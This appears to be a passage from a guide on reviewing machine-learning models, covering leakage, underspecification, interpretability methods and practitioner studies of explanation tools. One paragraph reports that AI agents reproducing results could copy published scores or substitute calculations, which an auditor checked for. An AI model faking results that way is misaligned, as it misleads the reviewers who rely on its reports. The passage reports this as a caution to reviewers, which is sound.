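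Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types of leakage. Four come from poor separation of training and test data: having no test set, preparing both sets together, using test cases to choose the input variables, and leaving copies of the same case in both sets. A fifth is using an input that the model should not have. For example, one study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The lender would make the same mistake by using the number of payment reminders, because it sends reminders only after granting the loan.

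In the other three types, the test cases differ from those the model is meant for. The test loans may be older than the training loans, so the model learns from events later than those it has to predict. The same people may have different loans in both sets. Or the builders may have left out borderline cases, which are usually the hardest.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that had complete code and data available. They found leakage in four, the only four that claimed complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three of them. In the fourth, it fell from 0.14 to 0.01 points on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. According to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, nobody could have found these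 errors by reading the papers alone, which is good evidence that reading code is worth the time.

A 2023 survey listed 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024 the list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list was compiled from reviews that had found problems, so neither number is a failure rate. Both may also be undercounts, since most of those reviews did not examine the code. Well-known papers can have leakage too. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that gathered over 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.

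The reviewer should find the line that separates the test cases and look for any earlier step that is fitted to the data. Filling in missing incomes with an average over all applicants is one such step, and it is easy to overlook. The reviewer should then check when each input's value became known. A surprisingly high score that drops sharply when one input is removed is a strong sign of leakage, though the input may simply be a good predictor.

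### Equal scores from different models

Even if the code has no leakage and the rerun matches the reported score, the retrained model may behave differently from the original. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out cases.

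Suppose two models are each right on 90 of the same 100 test loans. Model A is wrong about all ten self-employed applicants, model B is wrong about all ten who recently moved house, and nobody belongs to both groups. The models disagree on 20 loans, the most that these scores allow. If they had made the same ten mistakes, they would never have disagreed. If next year's 100 applicants include 30 self-employed people and ten recent movers, and each model keeps making the same kind of mistake, A will be right on 70 applicants and B on 90.

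D'Amour and colleagues also give an example with only two unknown numbers. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate of transmission and *D* is now the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*. A forecaster can therefore estimate β − 1/*D* from early case counts, but not β and *D* separately. Values of β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. But the model predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at once at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5 per cent in the second. The forecaster could not tell which peak to expect from the early data, however carefully they fitted the model.

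To test for the same problem in neural networks, the researchers trained 50 image classifiers with identical code and data, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on the standard test images was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but pairs of models gave different labels to an average of 16.0 per cent of the images. When the researchers pixelated the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the standard images only weakly predicted its accuracy on images damaged in this way.

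On ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in varied settings, pairs of models disagreed on 50.9 per cent of the images. Average accuracy was 25.9 per cent, so in many of these disagreements both labels were probably wrong. A larger type of model, trained on far more images, did better on both collections, but its versions still disagreed on 6.4 per cent of the standard images and 25.3 per cent of those in ObjectNet.

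The effect also occurs with undamaged images and with models simpler than neural networks. Ten versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. The researchers also built 1,000 weighted sums that predicted eye pressure from genetic data. These did about equally well on British participants, but their results varied far more on a test group that the study classed as non-British. A model simple enough to read can therefore be just as arbitrary a choice as a neural network when many alternatives do equally well on the standard test.

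These experiments date from 2020, and the larger model did better, so the exact percentages may not hold for current systems. The reason for the variation still applies beyond these experiments. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also points out that training tasks specify the right labels but not how a model should arrive at them. It adds that models often favour whatever pattern is easiest to learn, such as the water behind a water bird. Every rerun may then share the same fault, so agreement between reruns does not show that the models are right, although disagreement does identify cases that need attention.

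The reviewer should compare reruns case by case as well as by score, and look at which kinds of applicant get different results from one rerun to another. Approval should apply to only one trained model, because retraining produces a new model that nobody has reviewed, even if the code and score are the same.

### Changing one input

In most hand-written software, a programmer can divide the work into parts and change one without disturbing the rest. Sculley and colleagues explained in "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) why this often fails for trained models. Training adjusts all the weights together, so changing one input can alter the effect of the others, a problem called entanglement. Nahar and colleagues list it among the difficulties practitioners reported in the studies their review combined.

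Suppose the builders fit the lender's points model as a weighted sum, in which owning a home and being an existing customer each add one point. Among existing customers 80 per cent own a home, compared with 30 per cent of new customers, and home ownership is otherwise unrelated to the remaining inputs. If the builders remove home ownership and retrain, the weight for existing customers rises from 1 to 1.5, because it now includes the effect of the difference in home ownership: 1 + (0.8 − 0.3) × 1. An existing customer who rents gains half a point compared with a new customer who rents, though nobody edited the code for existing customers.

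In a real model, home ownership would probably be related to employment and missed payments too, so their weights would move as well. The same can happen without any deletion, for instance if a new version of the website records home ownership differently and the team retrains on the new records. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines will therefore miss much of what the change does. It is safer to run the old and new models on the same applicants and look at everyone whose result differs.

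### Code written by AI assistants

The team may have had an AI assistant write the training code. If nobody on the team then worked out why each step was there, the reviewer has less to gain from questioning them. An assistant's code may be tidy and run at the first attempt, so the reviewer cannot tell from its appearance or a successful rerun whether anyone on the team understands it.

AI tools can help a reviewer get code to run. Wang and colleagues asked agents based on four AI models to repeat the 1,029 results that people had already matched. The agents succeeded in 76.4 per cent of cases on average when given the paper and the original code, and in 92.6 per cent when given a package that another AI agent had prepared. The package contained repaired code, a software environment, scripts to start each experiment and a guide. For each unclear point in the paper, the guide listed the choice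 made by the agent that prepared the package, the reason for it and the results it affected. A team could require the same record from any AI assistant that writes its training code.

These success rates measure whether an agent can rerun an experiment, but a person may still not understand what it ran. A matching number also doesn't prove that the agent reran the experiment properly, because the agents could see the published scores. Wang and colleagues therefore used a separate AI auditor to look for copied values and substituted calculations. A reviewer who delegates a rerun to an agent needs the scripts and logs as well as the result.

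AI repairs can also hide what was missing. One notebook that Nguyen and colleagues tested lacked its data file. They had the language model Llama-3 invent a replacement, and all 24 cells then ran. This was enough for their study, which tested whether the code could run, and they said explicitly that reproducing the original results was a separate matter. A reviewer who accepted the same repair would be training a model on invented records, and no error would reveal it. For the tutorial with the missing function, Llama-3 wrote a new one, which may not match the author's. The reviewer should have the tool list every change, and ask the builders for the original before accepting a substitute.

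The reviewer can test whether the builders understand a passage of code by asking them to predict the effect of removing it, such as which applicants would get a worse score. The reviewer then removes the passage and retrains the model a few times to check the prediction. Even someone who knows the code well may get the size of the effect wrong, because the inputs are entangled. But a correct prediction about who is affected is better evidence of understanding than a fluent explanation, which the builders could have got from the assistant.

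## Reading the trained model itself

The reviewer should open the trained model's file, because the model determines the outcome of the next application, however well the builders explain their code. Models range from those that fit on a page to those that contain billions of numbers. Between these extremes, how much a person can learn from reading a model depends on its kind as well as its size.

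### Models that fit on a page

The lender's points model is about as easy to read as a model can be. Five numbers and a threshold replace its 32-row table and make patterns easier to see. A missed payment takes off two points, so an applicant with one can reach the required two points only if they are employed, own a home, are already a customer and apply at a branch. An unemployed applicant also needs every other factor in their favour. A reviewer can work this out in a few minutes and ask whether the lender meant to be so strict.

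A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until the path ends in an output. If no path has more than three yes/no questions, the tree has at most eight endings, and a reviewer can read them all. With up to ten questions per path, it can have 1,024. An input's effect can also differ from branch to branch. Owning a home might help self-employed applicants and make no difference to anyone else, so the reviewer has to compare branches to learn what home ownership does.

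A generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up separate curves, one for each input variable:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here β₀ is a fixed starting value, and each curve *f* gives the contribution of one input. A GAM for yes/no decisions outputs yes when the score is at least zero. Suppose the starting value is −0.4, an applicant's income adds 1.2, existing debt subtracts 0.9 and years at the same address add 0.3. The total is 0.2, so the model approves the loan. If the applicant had slightly more debt, and it subtracted 1.2, the total would be −0.1 and the model would refuse the loan.

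In a generalized additive model (GAM), the debt curve is the same for every applicant, so the reviewer can study it without thinking about the other inputs. In a GAM for pneumonia risk, a plot would show at once that asthma lowers the predicted risk.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that plots can mislead even a careful reader of GAMs whose curves come from small neural networks. In its example from a credit dataset, a reader might conclude that one input alone secures a positive result, although a small change in either of two others could reverse it. The reader has looked only at the applicant's own position on each curve and not at the values nearby. A plot may also miss a narrow dip in a curve, because software calculates the curve at a limited number of points and the dip can fall between two of them.

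Their remedy is a program that proves how low or high each curve can go within a chosen distance of the applicant's values. It ranks the inputs by how far each could push the score towards the opposite decision, then uses the ranking to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the result, provided the others stay within that distance. The method is fast because the program can examine each curve separately, which it could not do if the inputs interacted.

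### What people can work out by hand

Slack and colleagues tested the two tasks, running a model by hand and predicting the effect of a small change, with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network. The networks had three units per hidden layer and at most five inputs. Participants followed a worksheet through each multiplication and addition. The analysis covers the 930 people who answered a simple addition question correctly and said they had tried their best.

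| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Random guessing would be right half the time on each task and a quarter of the time on both. For the neural network, people's accuracy on the slightly changed input was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, even though they knew the network's first output and the completed arithmetic was still on the screen.

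The researchers also counted the operations each model needed for a given case. In one tree, a case that ended at a depth of five took 17 operations, and one that ended at a depth of ten took 32. Participants took longer as the number of operations rose for all the models, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell with more operations only for decision trees, although the paper's abstract states this finding more broadly. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than about 100 operations. Since the experiment had no trees or regressions of that size, the cause may have been the kind of model rather than the number of operations.

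Slack and colleagues also describe six earlier studies by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in all, on models made of if-then rules. More complex rules slowed people down but had no significant effect on their accuracy. Difficulty may therefore slow reviewers before it reduces their accuracy, and a reviewer with a deadline may stop checking well before making a mistake.

### What people notice when they can see the weights

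Running a model correctly is useful to a reviewer mainly if it helps catch the model's errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that computed a weighted sum. In the first three experiments, the model had either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others only the predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

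In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model were the worst, behind even people who saw no weights. But seeing the simple model's weights did not make people follow it more closely than people followed the eight-input model with its weights hidden. On ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate on average if they had adopted the model's price unchanged.

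The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which 750 other people saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

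In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimate for every apartment before they encountered the model, and seeing the weights no longer affected how well they corrected its mistakes. The fourth, with 800 people, used only the two-input model and warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the weights did worse, as they had earlier, if they got no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

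They suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Another possibility is that in the first two experiments, people who could see the weights had just guessed the model's inflated price and then stayed close to that guess. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect still occurred in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public. Slack and colleagues required only a high school education, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues deliberately chose laypeople. A data scientist would make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so the percentages don't show how a reviewer would score. The ranking of the models is more likely to hold for experts, because extra steps slow them down too. It is much less clear whether the weights would distract experts, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest data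 scientists as a group to study in future research.

In the apartment-pricing study, the researchers found a flaw by reading the model themselves. They looked at its weight for bathrooms, saw where it would go wrong, and designed the unusual apartments from that. They had built the model, though, and were looking for a flaw, while their participants were trying to price apartments. A reviewer's task is closer to the researchers', which is a reason to expect that reading a small model is worthwhile for a reviewer who looks for cases it would get wrong.

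### Questions a program can answer exactly

A reviewer who can't follow a model by hand can write a program to analyse it. Computer scientists have proved results about how the program's running time depends on the question and the kind of model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied four questions about a model with yes/no inputs. The lender's model illustrates them, with the same applicant as before, an employed new customer who rents, has missed no payments, applied online and was refused.

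1. *Smallest change: what is the fewest inputs that would have to change to reverse the result?* For this applicant the answer is one, such as applying at a branch.
2. *Checking a reason: do certain input values guarantee the result, whatever the others are?* Renting, being a new customer and applying online do guarantee refusal, because nobody with those three values can score more than one point.
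3. *Smallest reason: what is the smallest set of values that guarantees the result?* It is the same three, since dropping any of them would let some applicants reach two points.
4. *Counting: how many combinations of the remaining inputs lead to approval when some inputs are fixed?* If the only fixed input is being employed, the answer is eight out of 16.

A program can answer all four questions for the lender by trying every row. With 50 yes/no inputs there would be about 1.1 quadrillion rows, so the program would need a shortcut. For a weighted sum, it can find the smallest change that alters the result by sorting the 50 inputs, which takes almost no time. It works out how far switching each input would move the score towards the opposite result, sorts the inputs by that amount and switches them from the largest down until the result changes.

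Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the table below, a question is "hard" if no efficient method can answer it exactly for every model of the given kind. These hardness results depend on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

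| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Efficient | Efficient | Hard |
| Checking a reason | Efficient | Efficient | Hard |
| Smallest reason | Hard | Efficient | Hard |
| Counting | Efficient | Hard | Hard |

Finding the smallest reason for a decision is hard even for decision trees, which have a reputation for being readable. To guarantee a refusal, a set of input values must block every path that ends in approval. A program can quickly check whether a given set does this, but finding the smallest such set can require a long search, because one value may block several paths and different values may block overlapping groups of them.

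Counting is hard for weighted sums because uneven weights can produce a huge number of different totals. When the weights are small whole numbers, as in the points model, many combinations share a total, and Barceló and colleagues show that counting becomes efficient. They also show that finding the smallest change is harder for neural networks with 36 layers than for those with six, given a further assumption and a limit on how precise the weights are.

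### Combining simple models

Many widely used models combine simple ones. In a random forest, each decision tree learns from a different sample of the training data, and the trees vote on the result. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives an example with three trees that predict heart disease. The patient has blocked arteries, chest pain and poor circulation, and weighs 70. Two trees vote yes and one votes no. Blocked arteries and chest pain together guarantee a yes, whatever the patient's weight and circulation. No single tree contains this explanation, because it depends on how the votes combine.

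One way to analyse a forest is to consider every combination of endings, one from each tree. Three trees with ten endings each give 1,000 combinations, while 100 such trees give 10¹⁰⁰. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that the number of trees matters most. They studied Barceló and colleagues' four questions and the calculation of Shapley values, on which the explanation method SHAP relies. All five problems are hard if the number of trees is unlimited, even when every tree is tiny. If the number is fixed, all can be solved efficiently except finding the smallest reason, which is already hard for one tree.

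They therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. This makes a program's work easier, but the trees may be harder for a person to follow, since participants in the experiment by Slack and colleagues became less accurate as tree calculations grew longer. A model that suits both would need few trees and short paths, which may limit how accurate it can be.

Weighted sums lose their advantages even faster when combined. Suppose one model accepts totals of at least 100 and another accepts totals of at most 100. Both accept an applicant only if the total is exactly 100. Deciding whether any combination of inputs gives an exact total is a well-known hard problem. Bassan and colleagues used it to prove that finding the smallest change and checking a reason are hard with only two weighted sums. A reviewer could therefore understand both scoring rules perfectly without knowing what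 they do together.

How hard a GAM is to analyse exactly depends on the kind of curve it uses. According to *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025), a program can efficiently find the smallest change and the smallest reason if the curves are splines, which are smooth curves joined from simple pieces. If the curves come from neural networks or large sets of trees, both are hard to find in general, but a program can find them efficiently when each input has only a few possible values. Such a model is therefore easier to analyse exactly if a lender records income in five bands rather than to the nearest pound.

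It can be hard to find out whether an input ever affects a decision. In the lender's model, applying online changes the result only if the other four inputs add up to exactly two points. That happens for some applicants, as the six rows in the first section show. With many inputs and uneven weights, a reviewer again has to search for a combination that gives a particular total. Bassan and colleagues found this question hard for every kind of GAM they studied except those with spline curves and continuous inputs. A reviewer may therefore see a penalty on a plot and be unable to say whether it has ever led to a refusal, or could.

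### What a hardness proof means for one model

A hardness proof describes the worst cases in a whole class of models. It rules out a tool that is exact and efficient for every neural network, so a supplier who promises one is mistaken or using the words loosely. A particular network can still be easy to analyse. For example, a network with the lender's five inputs has only 32 possible input combinations, and a reviewer can list the output for each without knowing the weights.

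Izza and Marques-Silva proved that even confirming an explanation of a random forest is hard in the worst case. In the same paper, however, they explained forests of realistic size, most often in a fraction of a second, by translating them into logical formulas and giving these to a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to make a formula true. They looked for explanations from which no input could be dropped, which would be good enough for most reviewers and are easier to find than the smallest possible explanation.

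An efficient method for answering questions about a model doesn't show that a person can understand the model. A program can find the smallest change to the inputs that flips the decision of a weighted sum with 10,000 inputs, but nobody could keep that model in mind. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse only worst cases, that their comparison of models depends on which questions they chose, and that theirs is not the definitive notion of interpretability. Their results are most useful for helping a reviewer choose what to ask a program to find. For example, if an exact search for the shortest reason behind a forest's decision takes too long, the program may be able to find a reason that can't be shortened within seconds, even if a shorter one exists elsewhere.

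### Inside a large neural network

Exact methods have so far worked only on relatively small neural networks. Even the developers of a language model cannot fully explain how its weights produce its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain parts of this process by studying the network's internal activity.

One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network trained on the activity of the first. Researchers feed many texts into a language model and record the activity at one layer as a list of, say, 1,000 numbers for each piece of text. The autoencoder learns to turn that list into a longer one, perhaps of 10,000 numbers, and to rebuild the original from it. A constraint in its training keeps most of the numbers in the longer list at or near zero. Each position in the longer list is a candidate "feature". If one is active mainly in texts about medicine,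 the researchers may label it as the concept of medicine.

They can then test the label by steering, which means strengthening or weakening the feature and watching the output. If the label is right, strengthening the medicine feature should produce more medical text and change little else.

Researchers look for circuits to find out how parts of a network work together. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit as a graph that connects parts of a trained language model. In many methods, researchers alter one part and measure what happens elsewhere, but the paper proposes a method that estimates the connections instead. The computation it needs grows with the number of pairs of parts under study, and 100 parts form 4,950 pairs while 1,000 form 499,500. The number of parts that researchers choose to examine therefore limits how complete a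 circuit they can find.

### The case for reading internals, and the case against

Optimists argue that reading a model's internals could reveal faults that behavioural tests miss. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point out that two models can behave identically, one through sound reasoning and the other through a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. If researchers could see the difference, they could repair known faults at their source, find faulty reasoning behind correct answers and predict failures.

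Some attempts have succeeded. The Sieve project trained sparse autoencoders on computer code and found features related to regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Strengthening those features improved the language model's results on tasks that needed such patterns. In another case, researchers built a model that had to base its reading of knee X-rays on concepts that experts had named, and its performance improved significantly when experts edited its predictions. But the builders had to choose and label those concepts before training, so a reviewer can't apply this method to a finished model.

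Sceptics argue that many features don't behave like stable parts of a machine. Lee and colleagues, who hope that interpretation can improve, set out three objections. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours. The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, which gives a reviewer reason to doubt that the feature controls the behaviour. Several different features may also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

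In a 2024 example, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on one language model and used text in chat format to identify a feature linked to refusing requests. The feature did not carry over when the model processed ordinary web text. A reviewer who had accepted it as the model's safety mechanism would have trusted it where it did not work as expected.

A label can also fit all the evidence and still be wrong. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates English into Spanish and must choose a grammatical gender for a doctor. One unit becomes active whenever the system chooses the masculine form. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the unit could stand for "doctor" or for "male". In the first case, the system is choosing gender by profession, which may be unfair, while in the second the unit serves an ordinary grammatical function. Examining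 the unit on the original examples cannot settle which it is, so someone has to test a sentence about a man who is not a doctor.

Nobody knows how much of a large network's behaviour such accounts cover. Sieve and the X-ray model each concern a single kind of task, and improving a model on one task does not show how much of its behaviour anyone can explain. Calculating a percentage would require a complete list of behaviours, which nobody has for a general language model. It would also require a standard for what counts as an explanation, since an autoencoder may reproduce the network's internal activity accurately while researchers misunderstand half of the autoencoder's features.

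The evidence on whether separate analyses agree is mixed. Lee and colleagues report some signs that sparse autoencoders trained on different language models find a few of the same concepts, organised in similar ways. At a finer level, the concepts an autoencoder finds depend on the data used to train it. Two teams could therefore study the same language model with different texts and give a reviewer different lists of features, which might both be useful without either being definitive.

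In one language task, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. By experimenting with the inputs, researchers discovered that models could often get the answer right after seeing only one of the two sentences, because the datasets contained accidental clues. Sceptics see this as a reason to put the effort into testing. Lee and colleagues reply that someone had to think of the right experiment, and that a reliable method of reading the model's internals might have revealed the shortcut without that luck. Such a method would be valuable, but the failures they describe suggest that a reviewer can't count on one yet.

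### Deciding how far to read

The reviewer can start by running the model by hand on two or three real cases. If each case takes a few minutes and the inputs have clear meanings, reading the whole model makes sense. The experiments with apartments suggest that the reviewer should study each case and write down a sensible result before looking at the weights. The reviewer should then look for the largest weights, steepest curves and strangest branches, and invent cases that would expose them, as the researchers did with the extra bathrooms.

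Some parts of a model may make sense on their own even if the whole is too long to read. A GAM's curve applies in the same way to every applicant's score, and a path through a decision tree fully explains the cases that follow it. A single weight in a neural network has no independent meaning, and one tree in a forest contributes only one vote. For a forest, the reviewer can use a program to search for conditions that guarantee a particular result. If the program runs out of time, the reviewer has learned nothing about whether the model is sound and should record the question as unanswered.

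With a large neural network, the reviewer should test the model's behaviour rather than try to read its weights. Some researchers would require readable models for important decisions, but a reviewer usually has to work with the model the team delivered. Research on the model's internals can still suggest what to test. For example, if the builders say they have found the feature that controls how the model treats gender, the reviewer should ask which texts they used to find it, then try the same intervention on other kinds of text.

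## Using explanation tools on another team's model

A reviewer who cannot work out how a random forest or neural network behaves by reading it can use explanation tools, which summarise its behaviour in plots and scores. Many of these tools only require that the reviewer can run the model, so they work on models that another team built. Global explanations describe the model over many cases, for example by ranking the input variables by importance, while local explanations concern one case, such as why the model refused a particular applicant.

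### How GAM plots and SHAP scores work

A reviewer can read explanations directly from a GAM's curves, because the curves are the model. Software such as the InterpretML library ranks the inputs by their overall contribution (a global explanation) and lists how much each curve adds to or subtracts from one applicant's score (a local explanation).

SHAP produces similar plots for models that do not consist of separate curves. It divides one prediction among the inputs by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The share of input *i* is

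φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *n* is the total number of inputs. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have this applicant's values and the others take values from a comparison group, such as past applicants. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when *i* joins the group. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time in random order. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, so φᵢ is the average effect of adding *i* over all possible orders. The shares of all the inputs add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the comparison group's average.

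Seven inputs form 128 groups, counting the empty one, and a computer can go through them all. Twenty inputs form more than a million, so SHAP usually estimates each input's share from a sample of groups, although a much faster method exists for decision trees. SHAP ranks the inputs overall by averaging the size of each input's share over many cases, so an input that decides the result for one applicant in a thousand can rank near the bottom.

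### Correct scores that mislead

Suppose one lender's model gives 10 points to applicants who have both a permanent job (A) and a guarantor (B), and nothing to anyone else. A second lender's model gives 5 points for each. An applicant with both scores 10 under either model. Compared with someone who has neither, the Shapley share of A is:

- first model: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 0) = 5
- second model: ½ × (5 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 5) = 5

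B also gets 5 under both models, so the two explanations are identical. But if the applicant loses the job, the score falls by 10 points under the first model and by 5 under the second. The shares are correct for both models, but a reviewer who reads them as the effect of removing an input will be wrong about the first. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that supplements SHAP by letting people explore how inputs act together, which these shares don't show.

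A feature ranking can mislead when the same information enters the model twice. Suppose years of schooling and highest qualification each add 3 points to an applicant's score, and long working hours add 4. Hours rank first, although education adds 6 points in total. If the two education columns always agree, a model that assigned all 6 points to one of them would produce the same scores, but education would rank first.

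SHAP's results also depend on the comparison group. In the points model from the first section, applying online takes away one point, and one refused applicant would have succeeded by applying at a branch. If half the comparison group applied online, the group lost half a point on average, so SHAP gives this applicant's online application a share of −0.5. If nine in ten applied online, the share for the same applicant is only −0.1. A reviewer who saw −0.1 might well dismiss the penalty as unimportant, even though switching to a branch would still reverse the refusal.

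### Eleven practitioners and six problems

Anyone who knows the formula can work out these mistakes from it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether practitioners avoid such mistakes in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), the closest direct test of a reviewer's situation. They first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly went wrong in their work, and drew up a list of six problems. They then gave 11 other practitioners, also at a large technology company, a notebook containing a dataset, a model they had not built and an explanation tool. Six used a GAM, five used SHAP, and all had a printed tutorial.

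The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers planted four of the six problems in the data and raised the other two through questions.

| Problem | How it appeared | Practitioners who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Data changed over time | A question about whether a model trained on 1994 data would work now | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to diagnose errors | A request to suggest improvements from explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |
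| Missing values | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education included twice, in words and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours divided into bands such as 0–30 and 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different labels for federal employees | 1 of 11 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems according to the paper, although its own counts add up to 29, or 2.6 each. The 11 participants noticed the four planted faults in only 11 of 44 possible cases, but noticed the two problems raised by questions in 18 of 22. One of those two, whether a model based on 1994 incomes will work today, can be spotted without looking at a plot.

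The scoring was also generous. Kaur and colleagues named the input concerned in each question about a planted fault, and they gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any call for more testing. Participants nevertheless rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

The participants' comments suggest why. The artificial ages had produced a sharp peak in predicted income at 38. One GAM user said of the peak, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", then decided that it made sense. The plot had shown the fault correctly, but the participant took it as a fact about income. Another participant trusted SHAP partly because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right". A third became sceptical because it was unclear how SHAP calculated its scores, and wanted to go back and check every answer.

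Eleven people from one company are too few to estimate rates precisely, and the study differed from a real review in ways that probably made the faults harder to find. Most participants barely knew the dataset, had one session to study it and could not question its builders. A reviewer at a bank might have weeks, and could ask the builders why so many people were listed as 38 years old. Baghele's master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (2021), followed the same design with ten people at ING Bank. These participants also sometimes did not use the tools to their full potential. Unclear plots led them to reason from intuition, and some wanted to consult colleagues in other roles before trusting an explanation.

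### A survey with false plots

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. These participants could not explore the data themselves, but they saw the results of common commands that earlier participants had run. About half saw normal plots, and the rest saw plots on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important.

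Some of the results favour the tools. People who saw the false plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, so a plot alone did not reassure them. This effect was stronger with the GAM than with SHAP. GAM users also answered more questions about the plots correctly, felt surer that they understood them and found the work less demanding. These differences may not be due to the explanations alone, because SHAP was explaining a different model, a large set of decision trees. But the two models were about equally accurate, so a team that can choose between them has some reason to prefer the GAM.

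Lower confidence did not make people more cautious about using the model. Participants who saw false plots rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did, and few in either group mentioned suspicion. Overall, about two thirds thought the model was ready, 14.2 per cent were neutral and 18.3 per cent gave low ratings for readiness. Many gave intuition as their reason, and some made up stories to fit the plots. One thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they were more likely to have inherited money.

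Very few participants knew what the scores meant. On the local explanations, 5.6 per cent accurately described the score axis, and 1.9 per cent did so for each of the other two kinds of plot. About half did not understand the plots at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the recorded answers. Participants with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, which is encouraging for expert review. But that analysis was exploratory, and a participant with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the false plots.

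### The same task without ready-made plots

Neither part of the 2020 study had a group without an explanation tool, so the study could not show whether the tools made people better or worse at the task. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) included such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five conditions and asked each person five multiple-choice questions about a model of the same census data. Two conditions used interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, that let people change an applicant's details and see the new prediction.

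| Condition | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used, out of 5 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59.2% |
| GAM plots | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44.2% |
| SHAP plots | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42.4% |
| Explanation Dashboard, with a GAM | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 40.9% |
| What-If Tool, with SHAP | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 41.7% |

Two of the five answers to each question counted as correct, so someone guessing would have scored 40 per cent, and participants with tools did hardly any better. They may not have been guessing, because the researchers had written some wrong answers to appeal to anyone who relied on the most obvious feature of a plot or on common beliefs about income. But compared with participants who had no tool, those with any of the four tools spent about a quarter of the time or less and were significantly less accurate.

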